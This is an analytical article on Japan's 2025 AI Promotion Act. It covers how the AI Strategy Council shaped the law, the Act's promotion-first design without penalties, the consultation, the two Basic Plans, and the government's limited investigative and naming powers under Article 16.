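# Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act and the AI Strategy Council's advice

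## The Act and the bodies that shaped it

Japan's AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) is the country's first law devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). Its full title refers to promoting the research, development and use of "artificial intelligence-related technology". The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. Its 28 articles set out principles for AI policy, assign responsibilities to government, researchers, businesses and citizens, and create a headquarters under the Prime Minister to plan the policy. The Act does not prohibit any use of AI or require a licence for one, and it carries no penalties.

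Japan's Act has no penalties, unlike two comprehensive AI laws that came shortly before it. *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, compares the three. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses and allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. South Korea's law, passed in December 2024, prohibits no uses, like Japan's, but it lets a ministry order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000). According to *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's official page on the law, the government legislated because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and many of its citizens were uneasy about the risks.

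### Hard law, soft law and "basic" laws

Before 2025, Japan's rules written specifically for AI were almost all soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that rely on voluntary compliance, rather than hard law, which is binding legislation. The main example is the AI guidelines for business that two ministries published in 2024 and have kept updating. General statutes on copyright, personal data and product safety also applied to AI.

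Japanese ministries also use administrative guidance, which is non-binding advice or requests to steer private firms. Firms may decline, but many comply because the ministry giving the advice often makes other decisions about them.

The Diet has passed dozens of "basic acts" (*kihonhō*), which state a national policy, assign responsibilities, and leave the detail to later statutes, budgets and plans. The AI Promotion Act does not have "basic" in its title, but FPF classes it as a law of this kind, and its structure supports this. It refers to two earlier basic acts, on science and technology and on the digital society, and Article 10 directs the national government to take any legislative and financial measures the policy requires.

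The Act is hard law in form, but most of its requirements apply to the state, and the government still relies largely on soft law and guidance in dealing with companies under it. Yutaka Matsuo, the engineering professor who chaired the two advisory bodies behind the Act, thought the distinction between hard and soft law too crude. The Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the minutes of those bodies' joint meeting in December 2024, record his view that the proposed system might be the most advanced in the world. It would use soft law where that was enough, and give the government some authority to investigate and to ask companies for information. That description is generous, since a company that refuses to answer faces no penalty under the Act.

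### The council, the study group and the expert panel

The government set up the AI Strategy Council (also officially translated as "AI Strategic Council") in May 2023 as a panel of outside experts to advise it on AI. In July 2024 it added the AI Institutional Study Group under the council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law. The study group first met in August. Matsuo, of the University of Tokyo, chaired both bodies.

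The attendance list for the joint meeting of 26 December 2024 gives a fair idea of who was advising. Eight council members came: four academics, three company heads (from Sony's research arm, the cloud company Sakura Internet and the creative agency Cork) and a lawyer in private practice. The study group leaned more towards law and organised industry. Its fourteen attendees were five academics, five people from companies or industry associations (including NTT, Fujitsu and Keidanren, Japan's main business federation), two practising lawyers, a representative of an association of consumer advisers, and the deputy chair, Akiko Murakami. She heads the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government had set up in February 2024 to study and promote methods of evaluating AI safety.

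The study group reported to the council, which advised the Prime Minister and the ministers concerned. Both steps took place at a half-hour meeting in December at the Prime Minister's Office. Matsuo reported that the study group had met six times and heard from about 15 experts and organisations. Members approved the draft of what became the Interim Report, the basis for the bill, and Matsuo asked the government to prepare legislation quickly. Shigeru Ishiba, then Prime Minister, told ministers to bring a bill to the Diet at an early date along the lines of the draft, and announced that a headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers would direct AI policy.

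| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The government sets up the council |
| July–August 2024 | The government sets up the study group, which starts meeting in August |
| 26 December 2024 | The council and study group approve the draft Interim Report |
| February 2025 | They finish the report (on 4 February), and the government sends the bill to the Diet |
| 28 May 2025 | The Diet passes the Act |
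| 4 June 2025 | The government promulgates the Act, and Chapters I and II take effect |
| 1 September 2025 | Chapters III and IV take effect, and the Headquarters comes into being |

The Act makes no provision for outside experts, so the new headquarters created an Expert Panel on AI Strategy on 12 September 2025. In substance, the panel continues the council. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回） 議事概要* (2025), the summary of the panel's second meeting, lists 16 members present on 4 November, with Matsuo again as chair. They included all eight council members from the December meeting and five others from the study group, among them Murakami. These 13 had advised on whether to have a law and were now advising on how to run it. The three newcomers came from the AI companies ABEJA and Sakana AI and the advertising group Hakuhodo DY. Nobody on the list came from a consumer organisation.

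### The four chapters

**Chapter I (Articles 1–10)** contains the purpose, the definition, the principles and the responsibilities. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), is awkward in places, including the two-part definition in Article 2. The first part covers technology needed to "substitute intellectual abilities for human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means", or, more plainly, to do the work of human thinking. The second covers technology for information systems that use the first kind to process an input and output the result.

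The Act's definition of AI is very broad. It sets no threshold of computing power, does not mention machine learning or autonomy, and has no class of "high-risk" systems. An old rule-based program for diagnosing machine faults would arguably qualify, as would the newest language model. FPF points out that the drafters also did not adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, which had inspired the EU's. The breadth does little harm because the law has no penalties, so it makes very little difference whether a borderline product is covered. An amendment that put binding duties on some developers would need a much more precise definition.

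Article 3 has five paragraphs of principles:

1. AI policy is to follow the two existing basic acts on science and technology and on the digital society.
2. Japan is to keep the ability to research and develop AI at home and make its AI industries more competitive. The reasons given are economic growth and national security.
3. Promotion is to cover every stage together, from basic research to everyday use, since the stages depend on one another.
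4. AI developed or used for "wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods" may facilitate crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harms. Transparency and other necessary measures must therefore accompany research, development and use.
5. Japan is to promote AI under international cooperation and try to lead that cooperation.

Only the fourth paragraph deals with harm, which it attributes to bad aims or "inappropriate methods". That phrase could be stretched to cover careless development, but the examples are of misuse and infringed rights, and they do not obviously cover a capable system that goes wrong in its developer's hands. Transparency is the only remedy the paragraph names. The principles changed little during drafting. *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）の概要*, an outline of the bill (2025), already listed the four specific to AI, along with the responsibilities,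 the plan and the headquarters.

The rest of Chapter I sets out each group's responsibilities. Local governments are to make AI policies suited to their areas. Universities and research institutes are to endeavour to do research, spread the results and train people. The state must respect the independence of university researchers when it makes policy involving universities. Citizens are to endeavour to deepen their understanding of AI. Businesses are to endeavour to use AI actively, and under Article 7 they "must cooperate" with government measures, the closest the Act comes to a binding duty on private firms.

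**Chapter II (Articles 11–17)** lists the basic measures, all of which the national government must carry out. It must support research through to practical application, train specialists, educate the public and take part in writing international norms. It must also widen shared access to computing facilities and data sets, which matters to firms and laboratories that cannot afford their own. Two articles address risk. Article 13 calls for guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 16 calls for studies of cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, followed by guidance and advice.

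**Chapter III** contains only Article 18, which covers the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan. The headquarters drafts the plan and the Prime Minister submits it to the cabinet for decision. It is then published without delay. Changes follow the same steps. The Diet does not vote on the plan, so the government can rewrite its AI strategy in months. The plan can direct ministries and funding, but it cannot by itself impose duties on companies.

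**Chapter IV (Articles 19–28)** sets up the AI Strategy Headquarters ("Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters" in the official translation). The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and a minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The body that drafts the Basic Plan therefore has the same members as the cabinet that adopts it. The arrangement adds a standing task of coordination, a secretariat in the Cabinet Office, and the right to request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. One member had given a practical reason for such coordination at the December 2024 meeting, observing that some ministries took up AI energetically while others hardly did. The member wanted the Cabinet Office or a similar body to lead in getting ministries to check how AI was being used in their fields.

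The Act has four chapters followed by supplementary provisions, one of which requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if it finds that necessary. The provision sets no date for the review, so the government was free to start at once or wait for years.

### The two Basic Plans

The Headquarters started with the plan. At its first meeting, ministers discussed a draft outline that described AI investment in Japan as minimal for the size of the economy, The Japan Times reported. The cabinet adopted the final version, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The plan aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and sets out four lines of policy: using AI, building it, making it trustworthy, and adapting society to working with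 it. Its firmest numerical commitment is to roughly double the staff of Japan's AISI right away. The benchmark was Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people.

The better-known targets come from a draft of the plan, and the English translation of the adopted version contains none of them. Kyodo News' *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) reported that the government meant to raise the share of individuals using generative AI from about 25% to 50% and eventually to 80%, and to encourage ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) of private investment. Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* gave the same figures from the same draft.

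On 19 December 2025, before the cabinet had adopted the first plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, Ishiba's successor, asked for a fuller version by the following summer, with investment targets, institutional reform and a data strategy. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper for the expert panel, describes her request and the working groups that met in February and March to prepare the new text. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the government stressed the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks in the draft released in June, with models such as Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, in mind.

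Japan's cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) on 14 July 2026. The plan focuses on agentic AI (systems that plan, act, check the results and revise), "vertical AI" built for a single industry or kind of work, and "physical AI" that drives robots and vehicles. It also aims for "AI Sovereignty", meaning Japan should not depend too heavily on any one country or company. It cites projections of public and private investment to fiscal 2040: ¥23.1 trillion for vertical AI, ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI, and ¥68 trillion for "physical intelligent systems", a third field centred on semiconductors. These forecasts come from the government's economic councils and do not bind companies. To track nearer-term progress, the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) provides for yearly updates and monitoring against benchmarks.

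The second plan admits that Japan's gap with faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. Closing that gap was much of the reason for passing the Act, but the Act was only months old by then, so the widening is hardly evidence that it failed. On risk, the cabinet committed to carrying out the Article 16 studies in a "more agile manner" and to reviewing the Act "proactively and continuously".

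## The council's case for promotion first, and what the bill kept

### From an issues paper to a draft bill

The council issued its first paper, a tentative summary of AI issues, on 26 May 2023, the month it launched. That month the G7, chaired by Japan, began the Hiroshima Process on generative AI. The process produced voluntary principles for everyone involved in AI and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Both are soft law, and each country could decide how to make companies follow them.

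Some people around the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) wanted Japan to legislate on AI. In February 2024 four lawyers and a law professor attached to the party's AI project team published a draft on legal governance, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024). They asked whether Japan needed a law for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and pointed out that Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards one. The EU was about to put extra duties on general-purpose models that posed systemic risks, backed by large fines. They acknowledged that the American example was weaker, since President Biden's 2023 order on AI directly bound only federal agencies.

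In May 2024, a few months before the study group began work, the government's AI Strategy Team published a paper on how to think about a legal system for AI. Three of the five people who wrote the LDP draft joined the advisory bodies, Jun Okada on the council and Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai on the study group. Even so, the experts did not recommend binding rules for large developers. In the Interim Report they noted that other countries set their thresholds by the computing power used in training or by number of users, but that some newer models performed well without being large, so the choice of criteria needed more thought. This is a fair objection to a threshold based on size but a weak one to binding duties, since a law could define the models it covers by what they can do.

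Japanese officials had settled the bill's main lines before President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, so the change of government in Washington does not fully explain the choice to put promotion first. The revocation came during the public consultation on the draft report, and CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from a US think tank, places the bill in the context of a worldwide turn towards innovation in early 2025. But a Cabinet Office drafting paper from November 2024, since released, already contains a text of 28 articles in four chapters, with the names of the plan and the headquarters left blank. The text has no penalties and no special duties for frontier developers. The drafters took most of its structure from a 2014 law promoting health and medical research.

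The study group held its last hearing on 12 September 2024 and did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed the draft report. The officials therefore had a nearly complete bill before the experts had approved any advice. They may well have drawn on the hearings, but the Interim Report is still partly a justification of a bill that already existed.

### The argument

The case in the Interim Report comes down to five claims:

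1. Japan lags in developing and using AI, and will lose competitiveness if this continues.
2. The public is uneasy about AI.
3. Existing laws already deal with many of the harms.
4. Japanese firms take compliance so seriously that new rules make them more hesitant than they need to be.
5. Legislation should therefore step in only where voluntary effort cannot be expected.

The figures behind the first two claims come from a communications ministry white paper, a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG and Stanford University's AI Index. The Interim Report includes the survey results, and the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, adds investment figures and more country comparisons.

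| | Japan | US | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% | 34.6% |
| Firms that use it in their work | 46.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 72.7% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 74% | 39% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $0.7bn | $67.2bn | $7.8bn | not given |

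### Low use and its causes

Japan lags on all of these measures. It ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment, with about a hundredth of the American total. The figures do not show that regulation contributed to the lag, and Japan fell behind while it had no AI law.

In their November paper, the officials who drafted the bill attributed low use of AI mainly to worries about risks such as copyright infringement and to people not knowing what AI was good for, and did not blame regulation. Shoji Watanabe gives similar reasons in *AIの現状と課題* (2025), a set of slides that includes personal views. The slides list unclear benefits, fear of malfunctions, and too few IT staff in the organisations that would use the systems. The causes they give for the lag in development include shortages of money, skilled people and training data.

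These are good reasons for the state to pay for computing facilities, train specialists and educate the public, as the Act requires, but weaker reasons to avoid binding rules. At most, they suggest that a badly designed law would do more harm to a country that is already behind.

### What the 77% supports

KPMG surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Japan had the lowest share who thought current rules made AI safe to use, but its 77% support for regulation was in the middle of the 17, as the council acknowledged in the Interim Report. In its outline of the bill, the Cabinet Office compared support for regulation in Japan with that in only three other countries, and Japan's was the highest of the four.

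Taken at face value, the two answers favour a stricter law than the one Japan passed, which creates no offences and increases no penalties. A separate survey of 4,000 people, also cited in the Interim Report, provides more direct evidence. Asked what they wanted from government, 66% chose stronger legal measures against misuse of AI and AI-related crime, the most common answer.

The 77% figure works best as an argument for having some statute instead of guidelines alone, which is roughly how the council used it. A defender of the light approach could reasonably reply that "AI needs regulation" doesn't specify what kind, and that respondents may not have known how much existing law covers. These points weaken the figure as evidence for strict rules, but they don't make it evidence for light ones.

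The council's own evidence also suggests that oversight could increase the use of AI. One survey asked 620 people who were undecided about generative AI or did not want to use it what would change their minds. The most common answers, at about 22% each, were a proper system for monitoring and auditing its use, a way to tell fact from false information, and regulation of privacy and data leaks. The November drafting paper cites another survey, in which more than half of those who did not want to use AI in future, or felt unable to, gave worries about issues such as accuracy, safety or privacy as a reason. The drafters concluded that Japan had to reduce public anxiety to spread AI. Safeguards would then help promote AI, but it remains unclear whether voluntary ones are enough to reassure people.

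### Existing law and its gaps

A table in the Interim Report lists 14 kinds of AI risk and the laws that apply to them. Copyright law covers training on other people's work and imitating it, product liability law covers faulty AI products, and the criminal code covers fraud and defamation by deepfake. The council gave three recent cases in which criminal law had applied: pornographic videos altered to show celebrities' faces, a computer virus written with generative AI, and a fraud that used AI-generated images of women to extract money.

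The claim holds for deliberate misuse by an identifiable person. It is less convincing for harm that comes from how a developer builds or tests a system, because most of the listed laws were not written with AI developers in mind. The table lists no law for one risk, humans losing control of artificial general intelligence. The December draft also listed none for people who become absorbed in conversations with AI and take their own lives. The secretariat added the Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures after a member of the public suggested it, but that act states national policy on suicide and sets no rules for chatbots.

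The electronics industry association JEITA proposed that any new law focus on the risks in those two rows, which existing law covered least. The government noted the suggestion, but the Act does not single out either risk.

### Cautious firms and voluntary effort

The council wrote that new rules might make Japanese companies "hesitate unnecessarily" over research and new services, because these companies "are considered to have a high awareness of compliance" (AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group, *Interim Report*, provisional English translation of the December draft). It offered no data for the claim about compliance. JEITA, whose members are the sort of companies the council meant, objected that foreign companies supply most of the generative AI used in Japan, so the character of Japanese firms was a poor starting point.

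The Interim Report itself also contains some contrary evidence. It cites a survey by the consultancy PwC in which fewer Japanese firms than American ones were taking steps to govern AI risks. Firms that are anxious to obey rules may do little before rules exist.

The council wrote that a law can discipline companies, at home and abroad, simply by stating their obligations. If this is true, it supports a statute with duties and no penalties. This idea matters more to the Act's design than any other in the report. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, endorsed it in the consultation, preferring duties and responsibilities to penalties that might discourage research.

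The council therefore adopted the rule that the law should regulate only where businesses cannot be expected to act voluntarily. It did not say how to identify such cases. JEITA asked the government to state its reasons whenever it invoked the rule, and an association of financial firms asked for concrete examples. The council recommended legislation for two purposes: to give a central body authority over AI policy, and to let the government ask companies for information and cooperation.

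This order is sensible because a government that does not know how companies manage AI risks cannot tell where voluntary effort is failing. It should find out first and regulate later if it must. The official summary, the AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Overviews of Interim Report*, says in a note that "legal systems should continue to be reviewed" after these measures. But if companies withhold the information, or a serious harm occurs before the government has learned enough, the binding rules will arrive late.

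### The consultation

The government invited comments on the draft from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. According to the secretariat's report, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), the government received 4,557 comments. Of these, 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, and the two groups wanted nearly opposite things.

The choice between law and soft law drew the most comments from individuals, 975 in all. Many said guidelines and existing statutes were not enough and asked for legislation with penalties. They wanted developers to disclose their training data, and they wanted mandatory watermarks or labels on AI-generated content. The commenters, who averaged more than two comments each, are not a representative sample of the public, but their demands are broadly consistent with the survey results.

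Most organisations worried about burdens and asked for clear definitions, international consistency, and limits on what the government could investigate or make them disclose. Amazon urged caution about requiring companies to reveal training data or explain how their models reach results. Several start-ups and their representatives said that reporting duties could exhaust small firms.

Businesses were not unanimous. The newspaper publishers' association wanted a duty to disclose training data, while the recording industry association wanted companies to keep records of their training data and wanted AI-generated content to be labeled. SoftBank asked for the same rules for foreign and domestic firms, because some overseas companies might decide that the profit from breaking a rule was worth the risk of a penalty. NTT Data thought the law could usefully require developers to give certain information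 to companies that build services on their models.

Some commenters complained that the council had not heard from people whose work goes into training data. The study group's list of hearings includes Google, Microsoft, Meta, Japanese AI developers, a parcel carrier, a bank and the city of Kobe, among others, but no organisation of artists, writers, musicians or publishers.

To most comments the secretariat replied that it had noted them and would treat them as reference for future policy. The main changes in the final report were these:

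- It gives examples of what the government's guidelines might contain: measures to reduce inappropriate outputs, information about a system's risks, and suitable transparency about training data.
- It mentions that some countries require labels on AI-generated content or notice that a service uses AI, and says Japan should watch these developments.
- It adds the three criminal cases and two entries in the table of laws, on employment and suicide prevention.
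- It records Trump's revocation of the US order and stresses retraining and AI literacy.

A smaller change gave firms and individuals some protection. Under the draft, the government was to respect the rule of law and due process when it asked for information. The final version adds respect for fundamental human rights, "especially" privacy.

None of this moved the report towards penalties. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), the secretariat told the council and study group at their joint meeting on 4 February that the revisions did not change the report's substance. One member remarked that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation. Another wanted independent audits of the new leadership body's decisions where trade secrets or security prevented their disclosure. Everyone, including the three people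 who wrote the LDP draft, then approved the report without objection.

### Recommendations and the bill

The bill submitted to the Diet later that month kept the council's proposals for government structures almost intact, but it left out several of the proposals concerning the market or stated them more vaguely.

| Recommendation | What the Act contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A central leadership body with a basis in law | AI Strategy Headquarters (Chapter IV) | Enacted |
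| A national strategy or basic plan | Basic Plan (Article 18) | Enacted |
| Government guidelines in line with the Hiroshima Process | Guidelines in line with international norms (Article 13) | Enacted |
| A rule that clearly covers overseas firms | A duty to cooperate that draws no line between domestic and foreign firms (Article 7) | Softened |
| Promotion of voluntary safety certification | No provision | Left out |
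| Guidelines for government purchases of AI | No provision on purchasing, though the state is to use AI actively (Article 4) | Left out |

The drafters wanted a new headquarters and plan because the existing coordinating bodies, set up under the basic acts on science and on the digital society, would each have missed part of AI policy. According to the drafting paper, AI research, product development and use go on at the same time and affect one another. The science law covers only research, the digital law covers only the use of information, and neither has principles on national security.

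The drafters had the Hiroshima Process in mind for the guidelines but wrote only "international norms" into the bill, which leaves room for later agreements. Companies had asked for broad guidance that did not duplicate the existing guidelines for business. Going by the law firm White & Case's note *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the guidelines published in late 2025 fit that request at the general level. Their general policy is to match measures to risk, involve those affected, manage AI throughout its life cycle and adapt quickly. More specific recommendations follow for government, business and the public.

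The clearest retreat from the council's advice is on overseas firms. The council had argued that leaving them out could put Japanese competitors at a disadvantage, and suggested reaching them through their branches or representatives in Japan. The November draft has no article on this, and the drafters gave no reason. Without penalties, an express clause would have been hard to enforce, but it would have made clear that a developer with no office in Japan has the same duty as a domestic one.

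The bill's omission of third-party certification and purchasing guidelines matters less than it seems to. The council thought certification might become useful once international standards existed, and did not ask for it in the bill. Amazon, Microsoft and others said in the consultation that standards for auditing AI were still immature. Purchasing guidelines did not need a statute, and the economy ministry and the Digital Agency were already preparing them for spring 2025. Article 4 has a different purpose, as its drafters wanted ministries to use AI themselves so that the public could see what it was good for.

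The AI bill is stricter in one respect than the health research law it was modelled on. The health research law tells businesses to "endeavour" to cooperate with government policy, while the AI bill says they "must" cooperate. According to the Interim Report, cooperation is necessary because the government cannot otherwise learn what companies are doing or investigate serious incidents.

The wording on harm also became more specific after November. The early text of Article 3 warned only that improper development or use might infringe people's rights or interests. The enacted version gives examples of harm that are close to the complaints individuals made in the consultation. The drafters wrote that they had general-purpose AI in mind, not systems built for a single task, but the definition of AI in Article 2 has no such limit.

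### Use of AI since the Act

Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi M. Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed the results in the journal *Risk Sciences* in 2026. KeAi Publishing's summary, *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, reports that personal use of generative AI rose sharply after the Act passed and that trial use within firms approached international levels. But the gap in actual deployment between large firms and small and medium-sized ones did not narrow, and firms still rated their own progress in digital transformation near the bottom of the scale.

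The rise in use cannot be credited to the Act alone. The government's figure for individuals was already about 25% when it drafted the first Basic Plan, compared with 9.1% in the Interim Report, and generative AI was spreading in other countries too. The finding about smaller firms is more useful for judging the policy. "Promotional instruments lower the cost of trying," Wang said. They do not provide the money, technical staff or managerial authority firms need to replace old systems and reorganise their work, and small firms are short of all three.

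The paper's surveys also complicate the drafters' diagnosis. Japanese respondents scored among the highest of the countries studied on objective tests of AI knowledge, but were the least confident in their own understanding. The paper attributes Japanese reluctance to a lack of trust. If this is right, public education of the kind the Act calls for may do less than its drafters hoped, because people already know a fair amount.

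Wang and Yokoyama think voluntary rules can constrain companies in Japan because ministries are used to steering business through administrative guidance, companies care about compliance and reputation, and organised business works closely with government. Their argument develops the council's claim about compliance-minded firms more fully, but it shares the weakness JEITA identified, which is that a foreign developer with few ties to Japanese ministries has much less to lose by ignoring the rules.

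The authors see two further limits. Voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare but severe events, because a single failure can do great damage even if nearly every firm behaves well. A law built around promotion may also make it harder to introduce regulation later, when it is needed. But the authors note that the government can revise the Basic Plan every year without amending the Act, and that this arrangement survived a change of prime minister.

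## Investigation, guidance and the naming of businesses

Article 16, headed "Research and Study", is the Act's main provision on harmful AI. Three other articles support the government's studies and advice under it. Article 7 imposes a duty to cooperate, Article 13 provides for guidelines, and Article 25 allows requests for help. None of the four articles lets the government search premises, seize documents, fine a company or order it to change a product.

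### Article 16 in order

The government begins by collecting information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, which it can do even if no one has done anything wrong. In a January 2025 drafting paper, Cabinet Office officials wrote that they had in mind surveys of AI use by public bodies and companies, and of the state of research.

The government must then "analyze cases where the citizens' rights and interests are infringed" because someone developed or used AI for "wrongful purposes" or by "inappropriate methods". Article 3 contains nearly the same words, and the drafters gave an example of each combination there:

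| | Wrongful purpose | Inappropriate method |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Training a model on how to write viruses, so that people without expertise can make malware | Training on a site known to carry pirated works, and doing nothing to stop the model producing close imitations |
| Use | Generating a copy of someone's voice for a fraud | Typing customers' data or trade secrets into a system without knowing who will receive them |

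The pirate-site example shows that the drafters meant the wording to cover careless developers as well as criminals. But in all four examples a person does something plainly wrong, and none involves a carefully built system that still caused harm.

After analysing a case, the government considers countermeasures. It can also carry out "other research and studies" that help promote AI. Based on the results, it must give guidance and advice to research institutes, businesses and "other people", provide them with information, or take "other necessary measures". The drafters expected these measures to include public alerts, changes to promotion policy and reviews of existing systems.

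The guidance is ordinary administrative guidance, and under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act officials may not treat people unfavourably for declining to follow it.

### What the other articles require

| Provision | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 7 | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business | Must cooperate with national and local measures |
| Articles 6 and 8 | Research institutes and citizens | Are to endeavour to cooperate |
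| Article 13 | The national government | Must establish guidelines, which bind nobody |
| Article 25(1) | Ministries, local governments and public corporations | The Headquarters may request documents, opinions and explanations |
| Article 25(2) | Everyone else, including companies | The Headquarters may ask for cooperation where "particularly necessary" |

A bank that runs a chatbot has the same duty to cooperate under Article 7 as the company that built it. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, asked the drafters to explain why businesses "must" cooperate. The drafters answered in writing on 20 January 2025 that businesses expect to profit from a technology that can facilitate crime, data leaks and copyright infringement, so they may bear some responsibility for helping the state ensure it is used properly.

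This reasoning could have supported detailed duties, but Article 7 doesn't specify what a company must answer, by when, or with what documents, so a company that sends a vague reply three months late has arguably cooperated. Officials can still use the article to tell a company's lawyers that the law requires an answer.

Article 25 gives the Headquarters less power than it may seem to. The drafters intended its second paragraph as a fallback for when public bodies could not provide enough help, and expected the Headquarters to use it mainly to hear from outside experts. The Japanese text also uses a softer verb for requests under that paragraph (*irai suru*) than for requests to public bodies (*motomeru*). The drafting paper cites matching clauses in the basic acts on intellectual property and the oceans, neither of which is a model for investigating companies.

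On Article 13, the bureau asked whether the Hiroshima Process documents counted as "norms". Officials replied that basic acts use the word broadly. The government's commentary on the digital society act, for example, applies it to the OECD's AI principles, which are not legally binding. Officials also intended the word to cover related treaties, such as those on intellectual property. Since existing norms did not oblige countries to use compulsion, officials saw no problem in responding with voluntary guidelines. The guidelines may still matter, because the Act does not define "inappropriate methods" and officials would probably judge cases by them.

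### Harm that is likely but has not happened

In the December draft of the Interim Report, the council and study group wanted the government to investigate the cause when a serious problem infringing citizens' rights "arises or is likely to arise". Article 16 covers only infringements that have already occurred, which is clearer in the Japanese text ("has arisen", *shōjita*) than in the translation. The article also leaves out the word "serious", so officials can analyse small cases as well as large ones.

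The government may collect information at any time, and the clause on "other research and studies" could cover a near miss or a dangerous capability that a developer found in testing. The drafters' note on the last step of Article 16 also mentions alerts about cases that *may* infringe people's rights. Because the government can't force anyone to answer before or after harm occurs, it loses little by relying on the general wording. But no clause expressly directs companies to report a risk before it harms anyone.

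Members of the working group reviewing the Act discussed this problem at their first meeting, on 28 October 2026. The official summary does not identify speakers, but the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) gives the main remarks. One was that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 works in some places and not in others, and that it may be time to require some disclosures by law. Another was that Article 16 presupposes an infringement and is not a sanction, which raised the question of whether the government should be able to ask for reports when there is only a risk of harm.

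Japan's sector laws regulate AI close to the point of use, so they do not cover the stage when a company develops a model and experiments with it. A developer would usually first notice a dangerous capability at this stage, which may be before anyone's rights have been harmed.

### The legal basis for naming

No article of the Act mentions publishing a company's name. The idea became public on 20 January 2025, when officials described the planned bill to Jiji Press. Under the plan, the government would investigate malicious cases and give the business involved guidance and advice, and could then publish its name. The officials said the bill would not include penalties or improvement orders. They also wanted to inform the public to keep users safe.

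The Act differs from Jiji's account of the bill. Jiji reported that the bill would allow investigation of malicious cases that the criminal code and other existing laws could not handle, but Article 16 has no such limit. The officials also had in mind cases in which criminals might use AI for cyberattacks or fraud, or in which AI might promote discrimination, whereas the Act provides for analysis of cases in which an infringement has actually occurred. The Act also omits the power to publish businesses' names. Neither the drafters' answers to the Legislation Bureau, dated the same day as Jiji's report, nor the drafting paper's note on Article 16 discusses that power. A Cabinet Office summary of the Act from November 2025 lists guidance, advice and the provision of information to businesses, but not the publication of their names.

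Two phrases in Article 16 could still support naming businesses. One is the duty to "provide information", because the recipients include "other people" and a warning to the public could identify a product and its maker. The other is the catch-all "other necessary measures". The first fits better because the council wanted the government to tell citizens the results of investigations, and thought that information about AI providers would help users choose safe ones. The drafters also expected public alerts, which would often be useless if they did not identify the product.

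The government has a stronger basis for naming a company to warn its users than to punish it. A warning gives users information they can use to protect themselves. Naming a company for rejecting official advice, however, comes close to the unfavourable treatment that the Administrative Procedure Act forbids, and "other necessary measures" is a weak basis for that. Some Japanese statutes avoid this problem by expressly allowing publication. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act, for example, lets the labour minister publish the name of an employer that breaks certain of the Act's rules and then ignores a formal recommendation.

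Article 16 requires the government to base any action on the results of its studies, so it cannot use the article to publish a company's name on mere suspicion. In the Interim Report, the council also asked the government to follow due process, avoid arbitrary use of its authority and take account of confidential information. But the Act sets no criteria for whom to name and does not require the government to warn a company or hear its side first. It also has no procedure for correcting a mistaken announcement, so a company that objected would have to go to court.

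### A biased hiring tool from a Japanese firm

The council said the government should look into problems such as the screening of job applicants by strongly biased AI. For example, a Japanese company might sell employers software that scores applicants and ranks women below equally qualified men.

1. Rejected applicants complain. If employers turned women down because of the scores, the government has a case to analyse. If the vendor discovers the bias before anyone uses the software, the government can only gather information or study the risk in general terms.
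2. Officials ask the vendor how it trained and tested the software, and ask employers how they used the scores. Both have a duty to cooperate under Article 7.
3. Officials decide whether the method was "inappropriate". It might be if the vendor trained the model on past hiring decisions and never compared the results for men and women.
4. They advise the vendor to correct the model, and tell employers what they have found.
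5. If the vendor refuses, they can warn the public and perhaps identify the product. They can't order the vendor to withdraw it.

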